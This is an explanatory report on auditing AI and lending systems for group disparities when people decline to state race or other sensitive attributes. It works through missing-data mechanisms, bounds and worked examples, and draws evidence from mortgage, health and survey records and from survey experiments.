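# Measuring AI bias when people decline to state their race or other sensitive attributes

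## Why group labels are missing and what that does to a measured disparity

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to approve loans, screen job applicants, review claims and check identities. An auditor checks whether such a system treats groups differently by comparing its results across a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sexual orientation, disability or religion that people may not want to disclose. The usual measure is the disparity, which is the difference between two groups in an outcome or an error rate, in percentage points. If a lending model approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, the disparity in approvals is 20 points.

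Getting the labels is harder than doing the subtraction. The standard source is self-report, a person's own statement of the attribute, and researchers judge every other kind of label against it. Many people decline to state the attribute. Statisticians and companies have tried to work around this by wording the question so that more people answer, using a randomizing device to hide each person's true answer, estimating race from names and addresses, and combining a few volunteered labels with many estimated ones.

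### What a bias measurement needs

*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit, gives typical questions about real people, such as whether women get worse loan terms than men, whether insurers deny claims more often for patients with disabilities, and whether a face-recognition check locks out more Black users. To answer any of them, an auditor needs the system's output and the group for the same person. Some tests don't require real people's group labels. For example, a tester can feed a résumé scanner invented names common in different communities and compare the scores. But this measures how names affect the scanner's scores, and the gap among the employer's actual applicants could be larger or smaller.

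It is tempting to think that two half-complete datasets would do. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, describe a bank whose model decides on loans from savings and occupation. The bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations. The census has tables of occupation by ethnicity. The approval rate for an ethnic group is

P(approved | ethnicity) = Σ P(approved | savings, occupation) × P(savings, occupation | ethnicity),

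where the sum runs over all combinations of savings and occupation. The bank knows the first factor exactly, because it is the bank's own model. Neither dataset contains the second, since neither one links savings to ethnicity for the same people.

### Why a label is absent

Group labels are often missing because nobody asked for them. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, at 26 organisations, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Most had data on gender and age, but few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance. Company lawyers worried about privacy rules and liability, since data that reveal a disparity can be used in a lawsuit.

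Group labels are sometimes missing because the law forbids collecting them. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that such bans are often meant to prevent direct discrimination. The finance practitioners in the interviews said that US lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are nearly barred from collecting it for other consumer credit.

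A recorded label can also be wrong. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million US patients to their census responses. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health record for 19.3% of patients, and the two sources disagreed for another 8.0%. Most of these mismatches could have arisen without anyone lying, since receptionists sometimes fill in the box themselves, forms offer different options, and around 6% of people gave different answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Mismatches affect measurement in the same way whatever their cause. Together, missing and mismatched labels changed the estimated group differences for all 50 health outcomes in the study.

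The remaining people saw the question and declined to answer it. Survey researchers call it item nonresponse when someone skips one question, or chooses "prefer not to say", but answers others. A finance practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that response rates to optional demographic surveys were incredibly low, and the people they interviewed most often attributed low response to distrust.

Databases tend not to distinguish these reasons. One interviewee's platform had an "unknown" gender category that combined users who had never filled in the field and users who had explicitly refused. England's National Health Service separates the two. Staff should enter "Not Stated" when a patient declined to give an ethnicity, and "Not Known" when nobody asked or the patient could not answer. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle,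 2026) reports that 7.75% of 24.2 million emergency-care records were Not Stated, 5.67% were Not Known and 1.50% were blank. Acute hospital trusts recorded nearly twice as many Not Stated as Not Known, while independent-sector providers recorded 14% Not Stated and 25% Not Known. Independent providers could probably fill in many of their missing ethnicities by asking patients, but this would do little for acute trusts.

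Of the reasons a group label may be missing or false, refusal is the hardest to address. An organization that never asked can start asking. If the law forbids the question, the label is missing for everyone, so there is no self-selected minority of respondents to mislead the auditor. False answers distort a measurement and can't be detected from a single file, but a second source can show roughly how common they are. People who refuse know the attribute and often have a reason for withholding it that no database records. That reason may be related to the attribute, to their chances of approval, or to both, in which case the people who answered are a poor guide to those who didn't. Asking again may bring another refusal, and looking up the answer elsewhere means obtaining information the person chose to withhold.

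### Dropping the blanks

The common response is complete-case analysis, which measures the disparity only among people who disclosed. It is usually the default in statistical software. *Modeling racial/ethnic differences in COVID-19 incidence with covariates subject to non-random missingness* (2022) cites studies of racial disparities in COVID-19 that dropped patients with no recorded race, even though their authors acknowledged the risk of doing so.

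Group labels are also missing in evaluations of deployed AI. Anterior, a company that automates insurers' advance approval of medical treatment, uses large language models to recommend either approval or human review. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared these recommendations with human reviewers' decisions in 7,166 cases. They took race from the clinical documents but could find it in only 920 cases (13%), so they could compare error rates by race only in those. The system erred in 6.7% of non-white patients' cases and 7.3% of white patients', with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.8 to +3.7 points. After they adjusted for clinical guideline and other factors, the interval extended beyond the 5-point margin they had set in advance, and they called the result inconclusive.

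That was the right decision, but the small sample is not the only problem. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation among the 920 cases, but not for the possibility that the other 6,246 differ from them. There is weak evidence that they do. Both error rates in the race comparison are higher than the rates in a gender comparison that used 6,505 cases (5.8% for women and 6.3% for men), though the difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

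### An example with 10,000 applicants

An invented population can show the error because its true disparity is known. Suppose 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B apply for a loan, and the model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The true gap is 20 percentage points. In group A, 90% of both approved and denied applicants disclose their group. In group B, 600 of the 1,200 approved applicants disclose theirs, and so do 600 of the 800 denied.

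| | Disclosed, approved | Disclosed, denied | Declined, approved | Declined, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,760 | 1,440 | 640 | 160 |
| Group B | 600 | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| What the auditor sees | by group | by group | 1,240 in total | 360 in total |

A complete-case analysis gives 5,760 / 7,200 = 80% for group A and 600 / 1,200 = 50% for group B. The measured gap is 30 points, 1.5 times the real gap.

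Applicants normally state their group before the decision, so the decision can't cause them to refuse. But a third factor can link refusal to the decision. Perhaps the better-off members of group B have more experience of lenders and guard their privacy more closely, and the model also tends to approve them.

Among the people in a group who disclose, the odds of approval equal the group's true odds multiplied by the disclosure rate of the approved and divided by the disclosure rate of the denied. In group B the true odds are 1,200 to 800, or 1.5. Half of the approved and three quarters of the denied disclose, so the observed odds are 1.5 × 0.50 / 0.75 = 1, an approval rate of 50%. If the two disclosure rates were swapped, 900 approved and 400 denied applicants would disclose. Group B's approval rate would then appear too high instead of too low, at 69.2%, and the measured gap would shrink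 to 10.8 points.

The rule also shows that a high refusal rate does not by itself bias the measured gap, even when one group refuses more than the other. Group B refuses four times as often as group A, 40% against 10%. If approved and denied members of group B had both refused at that 40% rate, 720 approved and 480 denied members would have disclosed, and complete-case analysis would have found the correct approval rate of 60% and the correct gap of 20 points. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, state more generally that complete-case analysis is valid if, among people with the same attribute (and the same values of anything else in the model), disclosure is unrelated to the outcome.

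### The three missing-data mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the standard classes with a survey of teenagers about cannabis.

- *Missing completely at random*: people with and without an answer do not differ systematically, as when a printing or software error makes some teenagers skip the question.
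- *Missing at random*: they differ, but recorded data explain the difference, as when cannabis users are missing more often only because they tend to come from poorer families, who miss more clinic visits, and the survey has recorded family circumstances.
- *Missing not at random*: whether the answer is missing still depends on the answer itself, alone or together with the outcome, after the analyst has accounted for everything recorded, as when users skip the question for fear that their parents or teachers will find out.

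The distinction matters because most imputation software, which fills in missing values from the other data, assumes that values are "missing at random", a term that does not mean random in the everyday sense. Hughes and colleagues stress that the observed data alone cannot show whether this assumption holds. The analyst has to justify the assumption using knowledge of who was asked and how.

In the 10,000-applicant example, the assumption is false and imputation barely helps. Among applicants who disclosed, group B makes up 9.4% of those approved and 29.4% of those denied. An analyst who assumes that the decliners follow the same pattern assigns about 117 of the 1,240 approved decliners and 106 of the 360 denied decliners to group B. The estimated approval rates become 50.4% for group B and 80.2% for the other applicants, a gap of 29.9 points. In fact, 600 of the approved decliners and 200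 of the denied decliners belong to group B, which the analyst could not tell from the disclosed data.

Complete-case analysis, which drops people whose labels are missing, can be the better choice when labels are missing not at random. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a study of alcohol and blood pressure. Heavy drinkers may avoid a question about drinking, but among people who drink the same amount, blood pressure probably doesn't affect who answers. It is then safe to drop people who didn't answer, but not to use standard imputation. Whether the same reasoning applies to an AI audit depends on the decision being audited. It would apply if applicants declined to state their race because of a general dislike of forms. It would not apply if income affected both willingness to answer and the model's decision, unless the auditor compared people of similar income.

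An odds ratio can sometimes be correct even when the measured gap in approval rates is wrong. Suppose approved applicants in both groups disclosed at two thirds the rate of denied ones. The observed approval rates would be 72.7% and 50%, a gap of 22.7 points instead of the true 20, but the odds ratio would still be correct at 2.67. Hughes and colleagues list this among the special cases in which complete-case analysis still works for logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds ratio would still be wrong in the earlier example, because outcome and disclosure are linked only in group B there.

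### How far the truth can be from the data

Without assuming anything about the people who declined to state their group, an auditor can calculate bounds, the smallest and largest disparities that any assignment of the missing labels could produce. In the example, 1,600 people declined, of whom 1,240 were approved and 360 denied. Each belongs to either A or B.

The gap is smallest when every approved decliner belongs to B and every denied decliner to A. Group A's approval rate is then 5,760 / (7,200 + 360) = 76.2%, group B's is (600 + 1,240) / (1,200 + 1,240) = 75.4%, and the gap is 0.8 points. The gap is largest when every approved decliner belongs to A and every denied decliner to B. Group A's rate is then (5,760 + 1,240) / (7,200 + 1,240) = 82.9%, group B's is 600 / (1,200 + 360) = 38.5%, and the gap is 44.5 points. No other assignment gives a smaller or larger gap, because moving an approved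 person from A to B lowers A's rate and raises B's, and moving a denied person from A to B does the reverse.

With 16% of labels missing, the gap could be anywhere from near parity to 44.5 points. Even a million applicants in the same proportions would give the same interval, because it comes from not knowing which group the decliners belong to, not from sampling error. The whole interval is above zero, so if the people who disclosed told the truth, the auditor can already say that the model approves group A at a higher rate.

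To check such bounds, an outside reader needs the outcomes of the people without labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes that audits disclose how many records lack a label and whether labels are missing more often for some groups than for others. It notes that New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, already requires the count of unknowns. In the example that count is 1,600, and a reader would also need its split by outcome into 1,240 and 360.

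In Tomar's simulations on US census survey data, hiding group labels changed which bias fix an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. This is some evidence that missing labels matter less than people fear. It doesn't apply to the error in the example, though, because the simulations hid labels only from the methods that adjust the model and still used everyone's true label to calculate the disparities.

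### Narrowing the interval

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a routine that econometricians use in this situation. They start with the range that the data alone allow, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows it.

Outside data can narrow the range of possible gaps even when it adds no information about any individual. Suppose the auditor learns from another source that exactly 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to group B. Then 800 of the decliners belong to B, and since only 360 decliners were denied, at least 440 of those 800 were approved. Group B's approval rate must lie between 52% and 70%, group A's between 77.5% and 82%, and the gap between 7.5 and 30 points. That range is roughly half as wide as it was without group B's total.

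Ramineni and colleagues apply the same logic to the bank that has no ethnicity labels, working through the joint distributions that fit both the bank's table and the census table. In 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables, the range they got always contained the true value. The average of the range was nearly right across all the audits, but in individual audits it scattered around the true value by about 15 points, which is a good reason to report the range instead of its average. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) also derives bounds, for labels inferred from proxies.

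An assumption can narrow the interval further, to a single number, but that number can be wrong. In the example above, assuming that labels were missing at random gave an incorrect estimate of 29.9 points.

Every method for dealing with refusals narrows this interval by adding data, assumptions, or both. A better question gets some of the 1,600 decliners to give their group label. Using a chance device to scramble their answers also adds data, but assumes that they follow the instructions. Estimating race from surnames and addresses uses census data, and the usual calculation assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname and place of residence. McCartan and colleagues report that this assumption often fails, and that the measured disparity is then generally too small.

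## Who declines: evidence from loan, health and survey records

A record with race left blank doesn't show which group the person belongs to, so researchers have estimated race from names and addresses, compared counties with different populations, looked up business owners online, and used answers recorded at later visits. Their findings differ on which group is most likely to be missing race data.

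### Skipped questions in Medicare surveys

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, surveys its members about their care. Dembosky, Haviland and colleagues (2019), in *Indirect Estimation of Race/Ethnicity for Survey Respondents Who Do Not Report Race/Ethnicity*, analysed 508,497 people's answers from 2013 and 2014. Overall, 3.7% did not report their race or ethnicity. The rate was 6.6% for Black, 4.7% for Hispanic, 4.7% for Asian and Pacific Islander, and 3.2% for white respondents.

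People who leave the race question blank may not be objecting to it. Some people skip many questions, perhaps because the form is long or hard to read. Respondents skipped the neighbouring demographic questions about as often as the race question. Dembosky and colleagues concluded that general skipping explained the higher nonresponse rates among Hispanic and Asian respondents, and most but not all of the higher rate among Black respondents. If they are right, a better race question would recover few of these answers, and an easier form might recover more.

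These rates are estimates, because nobody can count the Black respondents among people who didn't state their race. The researchers used Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname and Geocoding 2.0, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname, address and other administrative data. They tested whether people with a higher probability of being Black were less likely to answer the race question. This method assumes that names and addresses predict race equally well for people who skip the question and people who answer it.

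Suppose instead that Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods skip the question more often than Black people in mostly Black ones. The method gives people in mostly white neighbourhoods a low probability of being Black, so it attributes much of their skipping to white respondents, and its estimate of the Black rate is too low. The opposite pattern would make the estimate too high.

Still, skipping at these rates creates only limited uncertainty about disparities. If 6.6% of Black respondents are missing, the group's true rate on any yes-or-no outcome can lie anywhere in a range 6.6 points wide. For white respondents, the range is 3.2 points wide. So if the estimated skip rates are right, the bounds on the Black-white disparity are 9.8 points apart, compared with almost 44 points in the 10,000-applicant example.

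A survey of US veterans avoided the circularity by using answers that people had given earlier. In *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Need and Receipt of Support*, 506 participants (7.7% after weighting) had no self-reported race. The researchers filled in their race from the records of the veterans' health system, whose staff mostly record what patients tell them at enrolment or at a visit. General skipping can't fully explain the gap, because only 3.8% lacked an answer on ethnicity and 1.4% on sex. Some veterans may have been reluctant to state their race. The survey also asked about Hispanic origin separately, so some Hispanic veterans may have found no race option that fitted them.

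### Mortgage applications without a race

Mortgage records cover far more people than these surveys and show what happened to each application. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most US lenders to report their applications, including the applicant's race. When someone applies in person and declines to answer, the loan officer has to fill in the race from appearance or surname. Loan officers don't have to do this for applications by mail, phone or internet, so whether race is left blank depends partly on how the person applied.

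*Missing Race Data in HMDA* (Dietrich, 2001) examined the records for 1993 to 1999 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The share of records with no race listed rose for every type of loan. The figures for conventional loans, those without government insurance, show where most of the increase came from.

| Conventional loans | No race, 1993 | No race, 1999 | No race and applied remotely, 1993 | No race and applied remotely, 1999 |
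|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 11.4% | 19.1% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Home improvement | 16.9% | 31.9% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Refinance | 12.0% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 30.2% |

The share of refinance loans with no race recorded grew by 27 percentage points, and remote applications account for 24 of them. The internet can't explain all of that growth, because online lending began only in late 1996, and by that year the remote share had already climbed from 6.0% to 19.3%, presumably through mail and phone. The internet is a much better fit for home purchase loans, where nearly all of the growth in remote applications came after 1996. First Union, a bank that had pursued internet lending aggressively, had no race recorded for nearly 90% of its applications in 1999.

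Some of these values are missing for reasons other than refusal. Dietrich counted a recorded race of "Other" as missing, and his totals include loans that banks had bought from other lenders, for which the banks did not have to report race.

Dietrich left out purchased loans when he compared outcomes. In 1999, 56% of refinance applications with a recorded race ended in a loan, compared with 24% of those with no recorded race. For home purchases, the figures were 53% and 44%. Lenders denied refinance applicants without a recorded race more often (34% against 19%), but for home purchases the denial rates were almost equal, and the difference in the share of applications ending in a loan came mostly from withdrawals. Dietrich suggests that these applicants may have been shopping around. It is also possible that some of them gave up before they reached the race question, which would explain why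 their race wasn't recorded.

This pattern has lasted. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) analysed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and treated "race not provided" as a separate group. After they adjusted for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood, people in that group still had a higher risk than white applicants of leaving the process without a loan.

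To estimate which racial groups left the question blank, Dietrich compared counties. In counties where the Black share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, the share of refinance applications without a race was about 1.8 points higher, after adjustment for income, education, region and other factors. For Hispanic residents the figure was 1.6 points. For home purchase applications, both figures were well under 1 point. But county data can't show who declined, and the pattern would be the same if white applicants in mixed counties were leaving the question blank. Dietrich also had no data on creditworthiness. He cites an earlier study by Huck, of ten metropolitan areas in 1997, which found that applications without a race were spread fairly evenly across racial groups.

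Dietrich inferred that the recorded disparity in denials may be smaller than the real one, since both denied applicants and minority applicants seemed more likely to have no recorded race. Those two patterns alone don't determine whether the recorded disparity is too small or too large. In the 10,000-applicant example, the true gap in approvals is 20 points, and both of the following sets of disclosure rates fit his description.

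| | Group A, approved | Group A, denied | Group B, approved | Group B, denied | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 16.5 points |
| Second set | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 25.7 points |

In both cases, group B discloses less than group A, and denied applicants overall disclose less than approved ones. Yet the measured gap is too small in the first case and too large in the second. The mortgage records don't contain the disclosure rates for approved and denied applicants within each group, which would show which case applies.

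### Changing guesses about the missing borrowers

The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), a US nonprofit that tracks lending to minority and low-income borrowers, has changed its view of who the borrowers with no recorded race are. NCRC's *The Critical Need to Address Missing Data in HMDA* found that in the 2021 records, average income on applications without a race was $180,000, compared with $157,000 for Asian borrowers, the highest of any racial group. Borrowers with no recorded race also paid slightly lower interest rates relative to the market. NCRC thought white and Asian borrowers might make up a larger share of this group than of borrowers whose race was recorded, but noted that on other measures these loans looked close to the overall average.

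By October 2024 the coalition had settled on the second reading. Its research director, Jason Richardson, told *Fortune* that the coalition now believed borrowers who didn't select a race were about as diverse as other borrowers, though people used to assume they were more likely to be white (del Castillo, 2024, *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans*). From then on the coalition excluded loans to these borrowers when it calculated each group's share of lending. Richardson (2024), in *Mortgage Market Analysis*, put such loans at 12% of loans in 2023.

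Both readings could be partly right. If the better-off members of every racial group decline more often, the borrowers who decline will have higher incomes than other borrowers but a similar racial mix. Dropping them would have little effect on an estimate of each group's share of loans, but it could still distort a comparison of approval rates, because income affects approval.

In 2024, the most recent year counted, about 600,000 of 5.3 million loans (11%) had no race or ethnicity recorded, according to Richardson's *Lending Trends by Borrower and Neighborhood Characteristics*. The coalition's much higher figure for 2021, 23%, covers all loan records, including purchased loans, whose buyers are allowed to delete the borrower's race. The coalition still excluded loans with no recorded race from its analysis of the 2025 records, *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026).

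Missing race data for even 11% of loans is enough to put a headline finding in doubt. Among 2024 home purchase loans with a recorded race, 17.7% went to Hispanic borrowers, and the coalition reported that this exceeded their 16.8% share of the adult population for the first time. If race is missing from 11% of home purchase loans, as it is for loans overall, the finding holds only if at least about 10% of the borrowers without a recorded race are Hispanic. That seems likely if those borrowers resemble the rest, but much less certain if they are mostly white and Asian.

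Some of these blanks may also come from loan officers who never asked the questions. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the reporting law, fined Bank of America $12 million for routinely failing to ask applicants the questions and then reporting that they had chosen not to answer. In 2022 more than 7,000 loan officers recorded "not provided by the applicant" on at least 95% of their applications, a pattern that refusals alone are unlikely to explain.

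Missing demographic data is also concentrated among a few lenders. Half of all lenders report demographic information for at least 94.3% of their records, while a small set of outliers, which tend to be large, produced 79% of the records without it between 2018 and 2022. According to the CFPB's *Fair Lending Report Of The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2023* (2024), the rate of non-reporting has risen since 2019. Much of the apparent reluctance among borrowers may therefore reflect the practices of particular lenders. A regulator can improve the data by making those lenders ask, but the gaps complicate audits because a lender that treats groups differently could also be the one that doesn't record which group each borrower belongs to.

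### Small-business loans in Durham

None of the mortgage studies identified the race of individual people who left the question blank. Garcia and Darity, in *Self-Reporting Race in Small Business Loans*, tried to do so for the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave US businesses forgivable loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Owners had stated their race on only 486 of the 4,582 loans in Durham, North Carolina, up to February 2021. For the rest, the researchers searched company websites, LinkedIn, Facebook, directories of Black-owned businesses and other sources, and identified 297 Black and 1,384 white owners.

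Black owners who left the race question blank received loans averaging $51,549, while the 131 who answered it received $25,598 on average. After adjusting for the number of jobs, industry, lender, zip code and other factors, Garcia and Darity concluded that Black owners who reported their race received 52% less. They based the 52% on a regression coefficient of 0.521 for leaving race blank. That coefficient makes sense only if the model predicts the logarithm of the loan amount, in which case Black owners who left race blank received about 68% more (95% confidence interval roughly 36% to 109%). For white owners, the adjusted difference was about 10% and could easily be due to chance.

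Garcia and Darity interpret this as a penalty for disclosing race. In their model of the loan market, Black owners hide their race because they expect bias, and white owners hide theirs because they fear that lenders will favour Black applicants.

Disclosure may not have caused the difference. The programme mainly paid for wages, so larger employers got larger loans. Black owners who left race blank reported an average of 8.5 jobs, against 5.3 for those who answered. The loan per job was almost the same in the two groups, $7,897 and $7,754. The regression includes the number of jobs, but a 68% advantage is hard to reconcile with nearly equal loans per job.

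The search probably made this worse. Owners who answered the question entered the sample automatically, but those who didn't entered it only if the researchers could find them, and a business with a website and a LinkedIn page is likely to be bigger. The paper's totals support this. Loans to the Black and white owners whom the search identified averaged about $132,000, compared with about $97,000 for the roughly 2,400 other loans without a stated race.

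It is also unclear whether these owners were concealing anything. Of the borrowers with no race on record, 87% also had no gender on record and 89% had no veteran status. It seems more likely that the owner or the lender left the whole page blank than that the owner made a decision about race. This resembles the general skipping of questions in the Medicare surveys, but on a much larger scale.

The data can't show a disparity in approvals either, because they contain only loans that lenders had approved and paid out. They also don't show which group was more willing to answer. Of the owners whose race is known, 31% of Black owners and 16% of white owners had reported it, but those percentages could change a great deal if the race of the other 2,400 owners were known.

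### Race recorded late

Health records offer a cleaner test because patients come back and clinics often fill in missing race data later. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) used timestamped records of 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 US primary care practices, all of whom had a recorded race by early 2024. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half.

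Based on the paper's counts, about 75% of white patients, 73% of Black patients and 67% of Hispanic patients had a delay. White patients were therefore slightly more likely to have missing data at any early date, the reverse of the Medicare pattern. Patients with delays were older and less healthy, and visited more often.

The researchers then took 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, using only the 59% whose race was on file when the quarter ended. They repeated this audit as more race labels came in. The health outcomes stayed fixed, so any change in the results came from the missing labels. This method measures the error in complete-case analysis directly, which was not possible in the other studies.

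Nationally, the early figures were too low by about 2 points on average. Rates for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, were too low by 3.6 to 5.6 points, depending on the group. The gaps between groups were much more accurate, with an average error of 1.3 points for the same test. Sicker patients were missing from every group, so most of the error cancelled when the researchers subtracted one group's rate from another's.

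The cancellation is less dependable in smaller populations. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in rates of high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 percentage points. In single practices, 13.4% of the estimates for a group and outcome were off by more than 10 points. Small numbers probably explain part of this, since a few more labels will make a group's rate jump when it has only a dozen patients in a practice.

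Gosciak and colleagues also filled in the missing labels with BIFSG, which estimates race probabilities from first name, surname and place of residence. This made the rates within groups more accurate for all six outcomes, but it significantly reduced the error in the disparities for only three (diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests). The method often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for white patients, so its errors did not cancel as the original errors had.

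The study left out roughly 900,000 patients whose race never appeared in a usable form. Anyone who refused every time would be among them, and those are the patients who matter most for an audit. Most of the delays seem to have been administrative. They varied with the practice's record software, and the timestamps show when the data reached the registry, which may be well after the patient answered. Among patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a race, the proportion who were white differed only slightly from that in the rest of the data, which suggests that hesitance explains little of the pattern.

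### What an auditor can take from one setting to another

Racial groups differ in how often their labels are missing in both the Medicare and the primary care records, but not in the same direction, so an auditor can't apply a correction from one setting to another. For example, the Medicare surveys found that people with missing labels were disproportionately Black, but that doesn't justify a lender in assuming the same about its applicants. The link between disclosure and outcome within each group can be seen only in the primary care data, and only for people who eventually had a label.

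For sexual orientation and disability, even indirect evidence is harder to get. Each of these studies had a second source of information about a person's race, whether a name, an address, a public profile or an older record. Names and addresses reveal little about whether someone is gay or has epilepsy. Mortgage lenders don't have to ask about sexual orientation, though NCRC has urged the CFPB to require it. An employer could copy the health-record design and study workers who leave a disability question blank when hired and answer it years later. But people can become disabled in the meantime, so a late answer might reflect a new disability rather than one they had withheld.

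## Experiments on how to ask: wording, placement, promises and payment

Records of who declined can't show whether a different question would have got an answer, so survey researchers randomly assign people different versions of a form and compare the responses. Most of these experiments involve health surveys and censuses, not companies that run AI systems, and some record only what people say they would do.

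### Why people skip a question or answer it falsely

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) gives three reasons why a question can be sensitive. People may find the question intrusive whatever their answer is, and income is a common example. They may fear what would happen if an employer or a government agency learned the answer. Or they may be embarrassed to admit the true answer.

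These reasons affect a bias measurement differently. People who find a race question intrusive might skip it regardless of their race or the AI system's decision about them. Complete-case analysis would then still give the right disparity. Fear is more likely to depend on the answer, since someone with epilepsy has more to lose from a disability question than someone without a disability. Such fear biases the disparity only if the most fearful members of a group also have unusually good or bad chances of approval. Embarrassment can produce false answers instead of blanks, and a count of missing labels won't reveal those.

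Tourangeau and Yan conclude that false answers on sensitive topics are common and depend heavily on the situation, including the survey's design. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite their review as finding that 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreport it. False answers about race are probably much less common. In the mail experiment described below, people's stated race disagreed with their health system's records only about 1% of the time.

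### Promising confidentiality

Surveys can promise confidentiality to people who are afraid to answer. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experiments on such promises and found that stronger promises improved response by a small but statistically significant amount when the questions were sensitive, but that promises had no general benefit. Similarly, in an interview experiment by Singer, few people skipped any question, but on those that more than 3% skipped, people promised absolute confidentiality skipped less often than the other groups. Only some of these differences were statistically significant.

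Privacy assurances can also make people less willing to respond, as some early experiments found, perhaps because a long promise of secrecy suggests that something alarming will follow. If so, a short promise next to the sensitive question is safer than a page of legal text at the start.

Dillman, Singer and Clark tested two confidentiality statements on census forms sent to 30,000 households and found no significant difference between them. Telling people that the law required an answer raised completion, even when the notice appeared only on the envelope, but a lender asking for voluntary answers can't use that method.

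Who makes the promise may matter more. In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, Wang, De Viti and colleagues (2026) asked 494 Americans whether they would donate their medical records to help develop a treatment. Without any promise, 89% were willing to donate to a non-profit, so a promise could not increase willingness much. People trusted for-profit companies less, but promises such as anonymization raised their expectations of privacy almost to the level they had for non-profits. Adding that someone would audit the promise made little difference. A bank might therefore gain more from a privacy promise than a university would, but Wang and colleagues warn that companies could use such promises to collect data without protecting it properly.

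### Where the question appears

For *Impact of demographic survey questions on response rate and measurement* (2021), Ziegenfuss, Easterday and colleagues mailed a survey about the stigma of mental illness to 4,448 patients and members of a health system in the US Midwest. One third received no demographic questions, one third received questions on income, education, ethnicity and race at the end of the form, and one third received the same questions on a separate yellow sheet, marked as optional.

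Including demographic questions did not appear to discourage people from returning the survey. Without the questions, 34.2% returned it, compared with about 33% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Placement did affect how many people answered the questions. When they were on the main form, 32.7% of everyone in the sample answered at least one, compared with 28.3% when they were on the separate sheet.

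A larger share of people withheld their income with the separate sheet than with the main form, if we include the 71 people who returned the survey without answering anything on the sheet. Among only those who filled in the sheet, 10.5% withheld their income, against 16.5% on the main form.

| | Questions on the main form | Questions on a separate sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the survey | 489 | 491 |
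| Answered at least one demographic question | 484 | 420 |
| No income, among everyone who returned the survey | 85 (17.4%) | 115 (23.4%) |
| No race, among everyone who returned the survey | 14 (2.9%) | 75 (15.3%) |

Ziegenfuss and colleagues suggest that hesitant people didn't send back the detachable sheet, whereas on the main form they would have skipped some questions and answered others. An auditor who wants data on race should therefore be wary of putting the question on a detachable sheet with questions people dislike more. The sample was about 88% white and already had a relationship with the health system, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among loan applicants.

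### Reasons, boxes and a way to decline

Explaining why the data are needed might make people more willing to answer, but the evidence is thin. Researchers showed four demographic questions to 99 adults at two community centres in low-income US neighbourhoods and asked whether they would answer each one truthfully, answer it falsely or leave it blank. Some participants first heard an explanation, drafted with a community advisory group, of how the answers could improve care for people like them. Of those who heard it, 20% said they would leave the income question blank, compared with 35% of those who didn't. The differences for age, gender and race went the same way, but none of the four differences was statistically significant. The researchers also gave the explanation only on some days, so differences between the days' visitors could have affected the result.

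Some people leave race blank because none of the boxes fits. At clinics of a US nutrition programme for women and young children in 2010, race was missing for 26% of respondents on a standard closed question but 11% when they could describe themselves in their own words. For ethnicity, the figures were 43% and 18%. The box people ticked for race matched their own description in only 44% of cases, and the problems were worst for Latino, African American and Cape Verdean respondents. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, which discusses the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also cites evidence that open questions produce fewer unusable answers. But an auditor using open answers must decide which group "Cape Verdean" belongs to before calculating a disparity.

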